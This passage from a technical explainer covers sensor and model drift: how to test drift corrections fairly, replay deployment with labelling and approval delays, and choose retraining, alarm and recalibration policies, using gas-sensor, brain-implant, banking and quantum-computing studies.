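$$\hat{s} = r\,\frac{x - x_0}{x_r - x_0} = s + \frac{\text{noise}}{a}$$

This corrects both the offset and the gain, but it doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio. If two values of $s$ differ by $\Delta$, their raw readings are $a\Delta$ apart with noise spread $\sigma$, and their rescaled readings are $\Delta$ apart with noise spread $\sigma/a$. The ratio is $a\Delta/\sigma$ in both cases, because rescaling divides both the difference and the noise by $a$.

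In example A, the change in offset lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 73.9%. Subtracting a single baseline reading raised it only to 76.0%, while subtracting the average of 16 readings raised it to 83.4%. If the offset had not changed, subtracting a single baseline reading would have lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 76.0%.

Suppose the offset stays at 0 and the gain halves, so that the class averages are 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 2. Accuracy at the old threshold is 67.1%. Perfect rescaling puts the averages back at 0 and 2 but doubles the noise spread, so accuracy rises to only 69.1%. Recovering the other 15 points requires averaging repeated readings or replacing the sensor.

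### What a correction may use

In a fair test, a correction uses only data that would exist when the prediction is made. The evaluator also has to report, alongside the score, which new readings and labels the correction used, including any test labels used to choose its settings.

Whether a correction passes can depend on the application. Subtracting a month's average from all of that month's readings works for a laboratory that analyses its archive at the end of the month, but not for a leak alarm, because correcting the first day's readings requires readings from the rest of the month.

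Much of the research on gas sensors deals with correcting archived data. In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) sort 22 earlier methods by whether they need labels and by how much data they collect before each update. Many of the methods align whole batches, which Dong and colleagues say restricts them to offline or "weakly online" use. Only a few update after each reading.

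Two comparisons make a corrected score easier to interpret. One is the share of the mismatch cost that the correction recovers:

$$\frac{A_{\text{corrected}} - A_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}}{A_{\text{new}\to\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}}$$

In example A, this figure is 21% with one baseline reading and 93% with sixteen. The other test applies the correction to a period without drift, to measure how much the correction reduces accuracy when it isn't needed. That loss matters in operation because people may not know when a correction is due.

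### Thirty-six months of gas recordings

Researchers usually test gas-sensor corrections on a dataset that Vergara and colleagues recorded over 36 months. It has 13,910 recordings of six gases from 16 metal-oxide sensors, with eight features per sensor. The recordings are split into ten batches ordered by time, which range from 161 to 3,613 recordings each.

Researchers have tested predictors on this dataset under very different rules. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, compared shuffled cross-validation with training on the first five batches and testing on the last five. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes training on nine batches and testing on the tenth. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2021) trained *TDACNN*, a convolutional network, on one batch at a time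 and tested it on later ones. Zheng and Paiva (2021), in *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, used labels from batch 1 only, but their corrections also used all the unlabelled readings in each later batch.

| Labelled training data | Used from the tested batch | Predictor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled recordings from all batches | Labelled recordings | Random forest | F1 0.98 |
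| The nine other batches, earlier and later | Nothing | Several | 85–89% |
| Batches 1–5 | Nothing | Random forest | F1 0.56 |
| The batch before | Nothing | TDACNN | 81.5% |
| Batch 1 | Nothing | TDACNN | 72.2% |
| Batch 1 | All readings, unlabelled | Logistic regression on centred data | 70–75% up to batch 6, much lower later |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the predictors, measures and test batches all differ. The two random-forest rows come from one study and show the effect of the rules most clearly. The score of an ensemble that Vergara's team had designed for drift fell even further, from 0.98 to 0.29.

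Some of that fall probably isn't due to the sensors. *Anchor PCA* (2026) points out that the mix of gases varies strongly between batches. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, toluene makes up 79 of the 3,633 recordings in batches 1 to 5 and 1,754 of the 10,277 in batches 6 to 10. With so few examples, a predictor might miss much of the later toluene even if the sensors had been stable. A new-to-new control on the later batches would show how much. Batch 5 contains no toluene, so a predictor trained on it alone can get at most 79.7% of batch 6 right, and TDACNN got 73.9%.

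A changing mix of cases also disrupts corrections that use the whole later batch. Centring, which subtracts each batch's own average, treats any change in the average as drift. In example A, suppose the offset rises by 1 and the share of leaks rises from 50% to 80%. Without correction, the old threshold is right 88.2% of the time. The average reading rises by 1.6, with 1 from the offset and 0.6 from the extra leaks. Centring removes the full 1.6, and accuracy drops to 71.3%.

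On the gas data, Zheng and Paiva found that centring had the best accuracy of their methods on batches 4 to 7 and then became much worse. The mix of gases is unlikely to explain the failure on batch 10, because all six gases are equally common there, which is fairly close to the mix in batch 1. Something besides the offsets had probably changed by then.

Two more elaborate methods search for combinations of features that have the same average in the old and new batches. They also beat the uncorrected predictor, especially on batches 5 to 7, but Zheng and Paiva chose their settings by average test accuracy, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic. Both methods were also sensitive to outliers. When Zheng and Paiva scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 in batch 1, values in batch 2 reached as high as 2,624.

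Self-training did worse than no correction. It adds the predictor's most confident predictions to the training data as if they were true labels. After drift, confident predictions can be wrong, and retraining on them reinforces the mistakes. Requiring 99% confidence didn't prevent this.

Results for a drift correction should be reported in the same table as results without it, because correction can lower scores. Zhang and colleagues tested four classic corrections, each followed by a support vector machine. All four scored lower than an uncorrected support vector machine, whether training used batch 1 or the batch just before the test batch.

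### How much old data to keep

A few new labels can correct much of the drift if it is simple. In example A, one labelled reading from each class is enough to set a new threshold halfway between the two readings, which gives 79.3% accuracy on average. This is better than subtracting a single baseline reading, but well below the 84.1% possible with a large new sample.

The old readings can help to steady this estimate. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) makes the case for training on very few new labels without giving up the old data. How much the old data help depends on their weight. Suppose there are ten old readings per class and one new one:

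| How the threshold is set | Average accuracy on new readings |
|---|---|
| Pool all readings with equal weight | 75.2% |
| New readings only | 79.3% |
| Two thirds new threshold, one third old | 80.6% |

If all readings get equal weight, the outdated ones influence the threshold more than the new ones because there are more of them. Dropping the outdated readings leaves a threshold based on two noisy ones. The best weight for the outdated readings depends on the size of the drift, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand, so they also have to choose the weight at earlier cut dates.

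*When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines when older training data start to harm prediction. The researchers simulated 50 periods with 5,000 examples each, tested on the last period, and extended the training data progressively further back. When nothing changed over time, AUC rose slightly and then levelled off. When only the mix of inputs changed, AUC stayed level. When the relation between inputs and labels changed, AUC held steady at first and then fell as older periods were added.

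This is the important case for an instrument, because a drifting offset or gain changes what a reading implies. A changing mix of inputs was harmless in the simulation because the labels followed a logistic equation and the predictor was a logistic regression, so it had the right form for every mix. A straight line fitted to a sensor with a curved response could still predict poorly if most of the old readings came from a different part of the curve.

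Results on real data were less uniform. The same researchers predicted whether first-year students at 23 community colleges would return the next autumn, using records that went back to 2010 and testing on 2021. Adding older records made little difference at some colleges and helped modestly at others. At the rest, accuracy rose at first and then declined as older records were added. Across all colleges, no measure of change had a significant effect on AUC, but among the largest training sets, a bigger change in the relationship between inputs and outcome went with a lower AUC. How far back the training data should go differed between colleges, and it probably differs between instruments too, although student records aren't sensor readings.

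The newest data aren't always the best to train on either. Zhang and colleagues trained TDACNN separately on each of the first nine gas batches and tested it on batch 10. Training on batch 8 gave 72.2% accuracy, while training on batch 9, which is both newer and larger, gave 47.6%. That was slightly worse than training on batch 1 and nearly the worst result of the nine, so keeping only the latest batch would have been a poor choice here.

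### Hiding drift from a detector

Training on many sessions needs no new data, but pooling the sessions doesn't force a predictor to ignore what varies between them. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) pushes the predictor to ignore this variation, using only the order in which the training examples were collected.

A network turns each example into a set of features, and a drift detector processes the features in order. For each new example, it measures the distance to the nearest other example and ranks that distance among those of the earlier examples. The detector then works like a gambler who uses these ranks to bet that the data are changing. New examples tend to have unusual ranks when there is drift, so the winnings grow. If there is no drift, every rank is equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance that the winnings ever exceed 100 times the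 stake is at most 1%.

Training then penalises the network for wrong answers and for features that can be used to predict when an example was recorded. The network learns to discard those features, provided it can do the task without them.

In one experiment, models sorted handwritten digits into low and high, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The digit's colour did not match its label for 10% of the first half of the training data, 40% of the second half and 90% of the test data. A model trained the ordinary way relied on colour and failed badly on the test data. Majumdar's method did about as well as an established method that must be given the point where the training data changed.

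Majumdar describes three ways the method can fail:

- The drift in the training data may not cover the later drift. A robot trained with tables in varying shades of blue and green can learn to ignore those colours and still fail when the amount of red changes.
- The detector may be too weak, so that the features still drift in a way it can't see.
- There may be no useful features without drift, even though a stable rule for making predictions exists.

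The last condition is a serious constraint for instruments, because if a single sensor's offset drifts, every informative feature of its readings drifts too. If two sensors share the same offset but respond differently to the gas, the difference between their readings is informative and does not drift, so the method can find it.

The order of collection can also affect this method. The basic version of the detector can't distinguish a drifting sensor from a changing mix of gases, so on the 36-month data it would penalise features that identify toluene. A second version avoids this by comparing only examples with the same label. Majumdar's experiments used artificial data, coloured digits and a simulated robot, so the method's value for real sensors is still unknown.

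### Decoding movement across days

Drift correction is important for brain implants. Electrodes in the brain pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons, and a predictor called a decoder turns these spikes into text or movements of a cursor or robotic arm. Over days, the electrodes shift, the surrounding tissue reacts, and some electrodes fail. An electrode can also lose one neuron's signal and pick up another neuron that responds to a different movement. Neither a baseline nor a reference can correct this change, because the electrode is now recording a different neuron.

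Research teams therefore often recalibrate every day by asking the user to attempt a series of known movements. For a robotic arm with many joints, this takes several minutes each time, according to the *Datasets* page of the FALCON benchmark.

*Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding (FALCON) Benchmark* (Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of reducing that burden using five datasets: a person attempting arm movements, a person attempting handwriting, monkeys grasping objects, a monkey moving its fingers, and a singing zebra finch. Developers get plenty of labelled data from the early days and only a small calibration portion from the later ones. In the finger dataset, they get the first 60% of each session on the first four days and the first 10% of each session on the last four.

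The test recordings stay on a server, which passes the neural data to the decoder one time step at a time for the movement tasks, so the decoder can't use future readings. Each entry also belongs to a class according to the new data it used:

- *Zero-shot*: nothing from the later day.
- *Few-shot unsupervised*: the neural activity in the calibration portion, without the movements.
- *Few-shot supervised*: the neural activity and the movements.

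A further class, test-time adaptation, covers decoders that keep updating during use.

For movements, the score is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is the true movement, $\hat{y}$ the decoded one and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. A negative score means the decoder has a larger squared error than one that always outputs the average. At $R^2 = -0.60$, for example, its squared error is 1.6 times as large.

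A decoder with a negative $R^2$ can still have information about the movement. If its predictions were always exactly 2.5 times the true movement, $R^2$ would be −1.25, and dividing the predictions by 2.5 would raise $R^2$ to 1.

The table gives average $R^2$ on the later days. The "oracles" were trained on much more labelled data from those days than entrants receive, so they serve as new-to-new controls.

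| Decoder | New data used | Grasping | Fingers | Human arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | None | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Recurrent network | None | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| CycleGAN and linear filter | Unlabelled | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| NoMAD and linear filter | Unlabelled | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| NDT2, a transformer | Labelled | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Linear filter, oracle | Labelled, much more | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
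| Recurrent network, oracle | Labelled, much more | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| NDT2, oracle | Labelled, much more | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On the grasping task, the recurrent network's oracle scored 0.75 on both early and later days, so the later days were no harder, and the whole fall to −0.60 came from mismatch.

CycleGAN and NoMAD both align the new neural activity with the old. On grasping, most of their lead over the plain filter didn't come from correcting drift, because it was already present within the early sessions, where the filter scored 0.54, CycleGAN 0.61 and NoMAD 0.64. From there to the later days, the filter's score fell by 0.20, CycleGAN's by 0.18 and NoMAD's by 0.15. On the human arm data, alignment didn't help.

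Newer methods get more out of unlabelled data. The decoder in *SPINT* (2025) takes a few unlabelled samples from the new day as an extra input and needs no retraining. This decoder scores 0.26 on the finger task. In *NeuroLens*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use calibration data to work out the characteristics of each recorded channel. Their method scores 0.16 on the same task with no adaptation, 0.44 with unlabelled data and 0.53 with labels. Relative to the NDT2 oracle's 0.58, unlabelled data recover about two thirds of the loss and labels nearly nine tenths.

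These shares are rough because the oracle is a different model and not a true ceiling. A combination of several networks reaches 0.60 with only the small labelled portion. The finger task also has only four later days from one monkey, and the zero-shot score of 0.16 has a standard deviation of 0.16 between days.

FALCON scores handwriting decoders by the share of words they get wrong. A decoder with a language model to correct its spelling got 37% wrong on later days without adaptation, against 3% for its oracle. Retraining the decoder on its own corrected sentences reduced this to 11%. This is a form of self-training, which failed on the gas data. It probably worked here because the language model can use the plausibility of a sentence to correct many of the decoder's errors before they become training labels, whereas gas readings come with no such independent check.

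Lyu and colleagues also tested their model on the attempted speech of two people with paralysis, holding out the last five recording days for one and the last nine for the other. The model was more accurate than competing models at decoding speech sounds, but only after retraining on labelled sentences from those days. The result therefore measures how well the model adapts when it has labels, and the model might do much worse on a new day without them.

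All of FALCON's scores come from recordings in which the decoder controlled nothing. During live use, a person who sees the cursor drift left can push right, so a decoder with a mediocre score may be quite usable. Conversely, Karpowicz and colleagues warn that consistent scores may not give consistent control.

### Aligning 1,356 pairs of sessions

In September 2026, Zhao, Peng and colleagues published a much larger comparison, on recordings from monkeys, in *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces*. They trained a decoder on one session, aligned data from a later session with the first, and tested the unchanged decoder on the aligned data. Over 1,356 pairs of sessions, their method had a mean $R^2$ of 0.371. Its $R^2$ was negative for 6.8% of pairs, compared with 62 to 72% for three competing methods, including NoMAD.

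The competing methods had less information than the new one. The new method aligns the sessions separately for each target the monkey was told to reach for, so it requires the target of every trial it adapts on. The others align all the trials together.

This matters because, in most of the datasets, the monkey moves from the centre towards one of eight targets evenly spaced around a circle. If an alignment rotates the whole pattern of activity by 90 degrees, the new data still match the old data perfectly, but every target is in the place of another, so a decoder would get every direction wrong. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, $R^2$ is $2\cos\theta - 1$, which is 0 at 60 degrees and −1 at 90. Knowing the targets rules out such rotations.

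Zhao and colleagues tested whether the target labels helped in a separate set of 570 runs. Mean $R^2$ was 0.476 with the labels. It was 0.257 when the same method ignored them and aligned all trials together, no better than the 0.265 for the decoder without alignment, so the whole gain depended on the labels. The three competing methods averaged between −0.10 and 0.09 in these runs, below the unaligned decoder, although that decoder had the advantage of using Zhao's own model of the first session.

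The average over 1,356 pairs also combines very different results. Of those pairs, 820 come from a single monkey with 41 sessions, for which mean $R^2$ was only 0.158, while in three other datasets it was above 0.82. The total equals the number of possible session pairs within six of the study's seven datasets. Since each session appears in many of them, the pairs amount to far fewer than 1,356 independent tests.

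Zhao and colleagues used 20% of each new session's trials for adaptation, another 20% for validation and the rest for testing. They averaged results over five such splits per session, so some of the adaptation trials almost certainly came after trials in the test set. FALCON avoids this by taking the calibration portion from the start of the session.

The most informative comparison would be with a decoder refitted on the same trials with the same target labels. Each label roughly indicates where the hand is going, so even a crude refit might recover much of the lost performance. If alignment outperformed the refit, that would show it has a benefit beyond the information in the labels.

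## Running the predictor in real time

Most corrections for drift need data from the new period, such as a baseline, a few labels or a batch of unlabelled readings. A stored dataset contains all of these from the start, but in live use they arrive gradually, often after the predictions they would have improved.

Live use therefore resembles the chronological test rather than the mixed one. In example A, adding labelled readings from the new period raised accuracy from 73.9% to 81.2%, but nobody would have had those labels on the day the offset changed.

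Even the chronological test ignores some delays that occur in practice. It trains on every example up to the cut date, although the newest labels may not have arrived by then. If a crew has to dig up a pipe to confirm a leak, the label can come weeks after the reading. The test also uses the new predictor immediately, while many organisations check a model for weeks before they let it make decisions. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* (Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues) describes a bank, BGL BNP Paribas, where labels take about 10 days and approval about 28. A new model's latest training example is therefore about 38 days old on its first day in service. If the bank replaced the model every 30 days, that example would be about 68 days old when the model was replaced.

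The test period may also contain no restarts, and stored data contain only the kinds of drift that have already happened. An evaluator can add artificial drift to stored readings (a higher offset, a lower gain, more noise) to see how the predictor would perform, but has to guess which kinds to add.

### Replaying deployment on stored data

A replay is a chronological test that includes the labelling delay $\delta_l$ and the deployment delay $\delta_d$. A model trained at time $t$ can learn only from readings taken up to $t - \delta_l$, and can predict only from $t + \delta_d$ onwards. Real delays vary, so actual arrival dates are better than average delays where the records include them.

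1. For every example, find out when the reading arrived and when its label arrived.
2. Choose a start date, and train the first predictor on the labels that had arrived by then.
3. Go through the later readings in order. For each one, store the answer of whichever predictor would have been in service.
4. When the schedule calls for retraining, train a new predictor on the labels that had arrived, and put it into service after the approval delay.
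5. Apply the same rule to everything else that learns from data, including scaling, drift corrections and alarm thresholds.
6. At the end, compare the stored answers with the true labels, one period at a time. Late labels are fine for scoring.

In *Adaptive-Sensorless Monitoring of Shipping Containers*, Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025) used this method to test a system that estimates the temperature and humidity inside containers, mainly from the weather outside. Using 3.5 million sensor readings from 40,677 shipments, they tested the system on each of the 16 months from January 2021 to April 2022, training it each time on earlier data. They trained on a reading only if the container had already completed that leg of its journey, meaning one continuous stretch by truck, rail or ship, so no leg was in both the training and test data. This rule also excluded readings that would not have arrived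 yet, since a sensor at sea often can't transmit until the ship is back in range.

The system retrained its models only once a month, but it could correct their estimates in between. Readings on land arrive immediately, so the system could measure its error for each container before the ship left port. If moist cargo had made the humidity estimates too low on land, they would probably be too low at sea as well. With the best version of this correction, the average error at sea fell from 8.0 to 5.7 percentage points for relative humidity and from 2.43 to 2.24 °C for temperature. The temperature results varied more from month to month, and in February and March 2022 all nine versions of the correction did worse than the uncorrected model.

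Shen and colleagues simplified the delays by treating every reading on land as immediate and every reading at sea as late. Their replay therefore leaves out the gaps that would occur when a container is in a tunnel or a remote rail yard.

Using a live predictor can prevent the collection of the labels needed to check it. *TURBOTEST* (Manda, Sagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops Internet speed tests early by predicting what the full test would have measured. It was trained on tests that ran to the end, but once it is live, a test it stops has no full result to check the prediction against. The system does let highly variable tests finish, but those are unusually difficult and would give a distorted estimate of its accuracy. Letting a small random share of all tests run in full would avoid this. A leak detector has the same problem if crews dig only where it raises the alarm,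 because no one then finds the leaks it missed.

A replay can also show whether the predictor is fast enough. The speed-test system makes a decision every 500 milliseconds. The part that decides whether to stop took about 14 milliseconds on average and 133 at worst, not counting the time to prepare the inputs.

### Leaving the model alone, retraining on schedule, or waiting for an alarm

Keeping a fixed model takes the least work. Scheduled retraining replaces the model at regular intervals. An alarm policy retrains it only when a statistical test, called a drift detector, indicates that the data or the model's errors have changed.

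Simonetto and colleagues compared these policies on about 1.1 million of the bank's transactions, using a random forest to classify each one as accepted or refused. They trained the first model on 400,000 transactions and replayed the rest. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing, and suits data in which one class is rare.

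With both delays included, the best policy scored 0.5871, compared with 0.5909 without them. The fixed model scored only slightly lower, so even this small difference changes the estimated benefit of retraining considerably. Simonetto and colleagues calculate that ignoring the delays overstated that benefit by up to 40%. For this bank, a difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 3,000 transactions.

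The best policy was an alarm that monitored the model's errors. It retrained 32 times, while the best schedule retrained 136 times. With seven retrainings or fewer, a schedule was best. The comparison favours alarms somewhat, because it included over a hundred alarm settings and only seven schedules, and the best of many candidates on the test data is partly lucky. The choice of alarm also depended on the approval time. Of the 35 alarm settings that were among the best, 28 still were after the approval time doubled, but only 4 were after it halved.

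In a test on a public dataset of electricity prices, the task was to predict whether the price would rise or fall. With the same delays, which totaled 38 days, no retraining schedule or alarm did better than the original model, even with retraining every ten days. When the total delay was cut to 10 days, error alarms gave the best results if at least 12 retrainings were allowed. A plausible reason is that prices change within weeks, so a model put into use after 38 days has learned conditions that no longer hold.

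Frequent retraining can also help less than tuning the model once before launch. In a comparison without delays, tuning raised the score of the bank's model from 0.568 to 0.589. Retraining the tuned model every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 raised its score only from 0.584 to 0.589.

Manda and colleagues recommend periodic retraining for speed tests, where it takes only about an hour on four graphics processors for each accuracy setting. They trained on data up to January 2025 and tested on the next two months. At one setting, the median error was roughly 4% higher in February, then moved back toward the earlier results in March without any retraining. February had more slow connections with long delays, which the system handles badly anyway, so the increase looks like a change in difficulty that retraining might not fix.

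### Why alarms and confidence can mislead

An alarm on the inputs compares recent readings with those in the training data. It needs no labels, so it can react immediately, but a change in the readings does not always mean the predictor has become less accurate.

Such an alarm can fire when nothing is wrong. In example D, the heater voltage changes between periods, but the single-threshold predictor doesn't use it. An alarm that covers every channel would fire, and retraining wouldn't help. With enough readings, a statistical test will also detect differences far too small to matter. At the bank, Simonetto and colleagues tried 25 settings of an alarm that ran statistical tests on the inputs, and none was among the best policies.

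The alarm can also fail to fire while accuracy falls, because the probability of a leak at a given reading can change even if each reading occurs as often as before. Simpler alarms, such as one on the average reading, miss even more. Suppose the offset in example A rises by 0.5 while the share of leaks falls from 50% to 25%. The average reading is still exactly 1, so an alarm on the average doesn't fire, but accuracy at the old threshold drops from 84.1% to 75.2%.

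An alarm on the predictor's errors measures the harm directly, but only once the labels arrive. At the bank, it would flag a bad day ten days later.

Another idea is to monitor the predictor's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Jourdan, Sen and colleagues tested this in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021), using seven kinds of classifier and the 36-month gas recordings. They trained each classifier on half of the data from the first ten months, then tested it on the other half and on the remaining 26 months. Accuracy fell steeply for every classifier, but confidence fell noticeably for only some, most clearly for the random forest.

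Jourdan and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is 95% confident on average and right 60% of the time, the gap is 35 points. All seven classifiers had small gaps on held-out readings from the first ten months and much larger ones later, so good calibration before launch did not show that it would deteriorate. The random forest's calibration deteriorated least. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble overfit to different details of the training data, so they disagree more on unfamiliar readings, which lowers their combined confidence.

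Confidence can even rise as accuracy falls. If the predictor in example A calculates the probability of a leak correctly for the old period, its average confidence and its accuracy in that period are both 84.1%. After the offset rises by 1, its accuracy falls to 73.9%, but its average confidence rises to 85.9%. The higher offset moves leak readings away from the threshold and "no leak" readings toward it, and the first change raises average confidence more than the second lowers it.

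An alarm triggered by the model's inputs or confidence is a good reason to collect a few labels or take a reference reading, but not to replace the model automatically.

### Frequent checks against a known answer

A reference with a known answer, like the steel weight on a scale, avoids much of this ambiguity.

Yousuf and Sofi (2026), in *Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs*, used the same idea to test software on noisy quantum computers. They ran a trusted version of a program eight times on the machine and stored the outcome frequencies as a reference. They then ran the version under test and rejected it if its outcomes differed from the reference more than expected by chance. If the machine's noise changes after calibration, the test starts to reject correct programs.

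Yousuf and Sofi compared three policies: keeping the old reference, making a "sentinel" check before each batch of tests, and recalibrating in the same session as the tests. The sentinel check runs the trusted program twice and repeats the full calibration only if the outcomes no longer match the reference. They simulated drift by raising the noise level between calibration and testing. The table shows the share of correct runs rejected, averaged over four programs.

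| Rise in noise | Old reference | Sentinel check | Checks that led to recalibration | Same-session calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 11% | 0% |
| 25% | 35.2% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |

The results behind the averages vary widely between programs. With 25% more noise, using the old reference meant rejecting 62% of one program's correct runs and none of another's.

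On a real IBM machine, each run took about 1.1 seconds, so a full calibration of 8 runs took about 9 seconds and a sentinel check of 2 runs took about 2 seconds. If a check leads to recalibration with probability $p$, using the sentinel takes $2 + 8p$ runs on average, compared with 8 for calibrating every time. The sentinel therefore saves runs only if fewer than 75% of checks lead to recalibration.

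Yousuf and Sofi also measured real drift in eight sessions over 26 hours. With old references, the test rejected 27.4% of correct runs in later sessions, and the sentinel reduced this to 1.8%. It triggered recalibration in 31 of 56 comparisons, including 9 in which the old reference would have caused no false rejection. At that rate, it uses an average of 6.4 runs, which saves less than two seconds compared with recalibrating every time. The same percentage saving would matter much more for a sensor whose calibration takes a technician half a day.

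Recalibration can also be continuous. In quantum error correction, a decoder uses repeated check measurements to infer whether an error has flipped the stored information. To do this, it needs estimates of how likely each kind of error is. Pancotti, Saravanan and Svore (2026), in *Exact learning of quantum noise with tensor networks*, simulated 20 steps of drift in these probabilities. At each step, they used new data to update the previous estimates instead of starting again. The updated decoder made nearly as few errors as one given the true probabilities.

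Pancotti and colleagues updated the decoder with data from each step and then scored it on that same step, so their test is closer to a new-to-new control than to live use. In live use, a decoder updated on today's data would be used on tomorrow's. They also don't show how the decoder would have performed without updates, so the benefit of updating is unknown.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

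An evaluator who can't keep a predictor accurate can still try to report how uncertain its estimates are. Conformal prediction does this by turning each estimate into an interval. In a simple version, the evaluator collects the predictor's errors on labelled readings, finds the size that 90% of them stay below, and extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new estimate. If nothing drifts, about 90% of the intervals contain the true value.

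If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a 90% interval extends 1.64 on either side of the estimate. If the offset then rises by 1, the estimates are 1 too high on average, and only 73.6% of the intervals contain the true value.

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the width in response to its own misses. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and $\alpha_i$ the rate used to set the width of interval $i$. After the label arrives, the rule is

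$$\alpha_{i+1} = \alpha_i + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_i)$$

where $\text{err}_i$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\gamma = 0.03$, a miss lowers the rate by 0.027 and a hit raises it by 0.003:

| Result of the last prediction | Rate for the next interval | Distance on either side |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.100 | 1.64 |
| Miss | 0.073 | 1.79 |
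| Miss | 0.046 | 2.00 |
| Hit | 0.049 | 1.97 |

Spencer, Nicholls and Caprio (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, applied this rule to a model running on an IBM quantum processor. They give the bound

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{err}_i - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{N\gamma}$$

The bound holds for any drift. With the numbers above, the right side is $31/N$, so after 1,000 predictions the miss rate must be within 3.1 percentage points of the target. After 100 predictions the bound is 31 points, which is nearly useless.

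The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Intervals that contain the true value every time for nine days and never on the tenth would satisfy it. The intervals can also become too wide to be informative. To get back to 90% after the offset rises by 1, they must extend 2.28 on either side, which corresponds to a rate of 0.022 on the old errors. A single miss then makes the rate negative, and the rule includes every possible value until two hits bring the rate back above zero. A smaller step size would prevent this but would make the intervals slower to adapt.

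In the experiment, the adaptive intervals reached the 90% target, and their coverage was steadier over time than that of intervals without the rule. The researchers ran all 10,000 inputs on a single day, so the result doesn't cover drift over weeks. They also generated the true values themselves, so they had every label immediately, as the rule requires. At the bank, the rule could not respond to a miss for ten days.

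### What a bound on deployment risk assumes

A mathematical bound might seem to offer a way to plan ahead without waiting for labels. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, proves one for a predictor that nobody updates. Let $r(t)$ be its expected loss at time $t$, over a period of length $T$. Then

$$\text{Var}(r) \le \frac{\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|J_f(X_t)\,\dot X_t\bigr\|^2\,dt$$

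Here $\dot X_t$ is how fast and in what direction the readings are drifting, and $J_f$ is the sensitivity of the predictor's output to each input. Their product is the rate at which drift changes the output. If the readings drift only in a direction that doesn't affect the output, such as a change in a heater voltage the predictor doesn't use, the product is zero and the drift is harmless.

The proof assumes that:

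- the predictor stays fixed
- the readings change without jumps, which rules out restarts
- a given reading always implies the same label probabilities, which rules out most drift in an instrument's offset or gain
- the expected loss changes by at most $\beta$ times as much as the predictor's output.

The last assumption can fail even when the others hold. In simulations where the label probabilities varied with the reading, the bound failed in all 400 runs of a model trained to be insensitive to the drift. Landers proves a second version that held in every run, but it has an extra term that depends on how the labels vary with the readings. Both versions depend on the future path of the drift, so nobody can calculate them in advance without forecasting it.

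The bound limits how much the risk varies, not how high it is. For example, the risk of a predictor with a constant 40% error rate has zero variance. Landers trained neural networks on early batches of five gases from the 36-month recordings and tested them on the last five batches. Making the network less sensitive in all directions cut the variance of its loss from 0.646 to 0.021, but also lowered its accuracy, averaged over the gases, from 57.6% to 50.3%. Reducing sensitivity only in the four directions in which earlier readings had drifted cut the variance less, to 0.340, but raised accuracy to 68.0%.

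### How often to recalibrate

A replay measures the predictor's accuracy at each age, counted from its newest training data, which the evaluator needs to set a schedule. Suppose the offset of the instrument in example A rises steadily by 0.1 a week. The threshold's accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster, from 84.1% just after recalibration to 82.2% after four weeks and 73.9% after ten.

Suppose also that the instrument takes 1,000 readings a week, each additional mistake costs $20, a recalibration costs $1,000 including the labels, and accuracy must not fall below 82%. If recalibration happens every $k$ weeks and takes effect after a delay of $d$ weeks, the average weekly cost is

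$$\frac{1000 + 20 \times 1000 \times \sum_{j=d}^{d+k-1}\,(A_0 - A_j)}{k}$$

where $A_j$ is the accuracy at an age of $j$ weeks.

| Weeks between recalibrations | Lowest accuracy, no delay | Weekly cost, no delay | Lowest accuracy, two-week delay | Weekly cost, two-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | $1,000 | 83.7% | $1,096 |
| 2 | 84.0% | $512 | 83.1% | $655 |
| 3 | 83.7% | $373 | 82.2% | $563 |
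| 4 | 83.1% | $334 | 81.2% | $567 |
| 5 | 82.2% | $342 | 80.0% | $618 |
| 6 | 81.2% | $382 | 78.7% | $697 |

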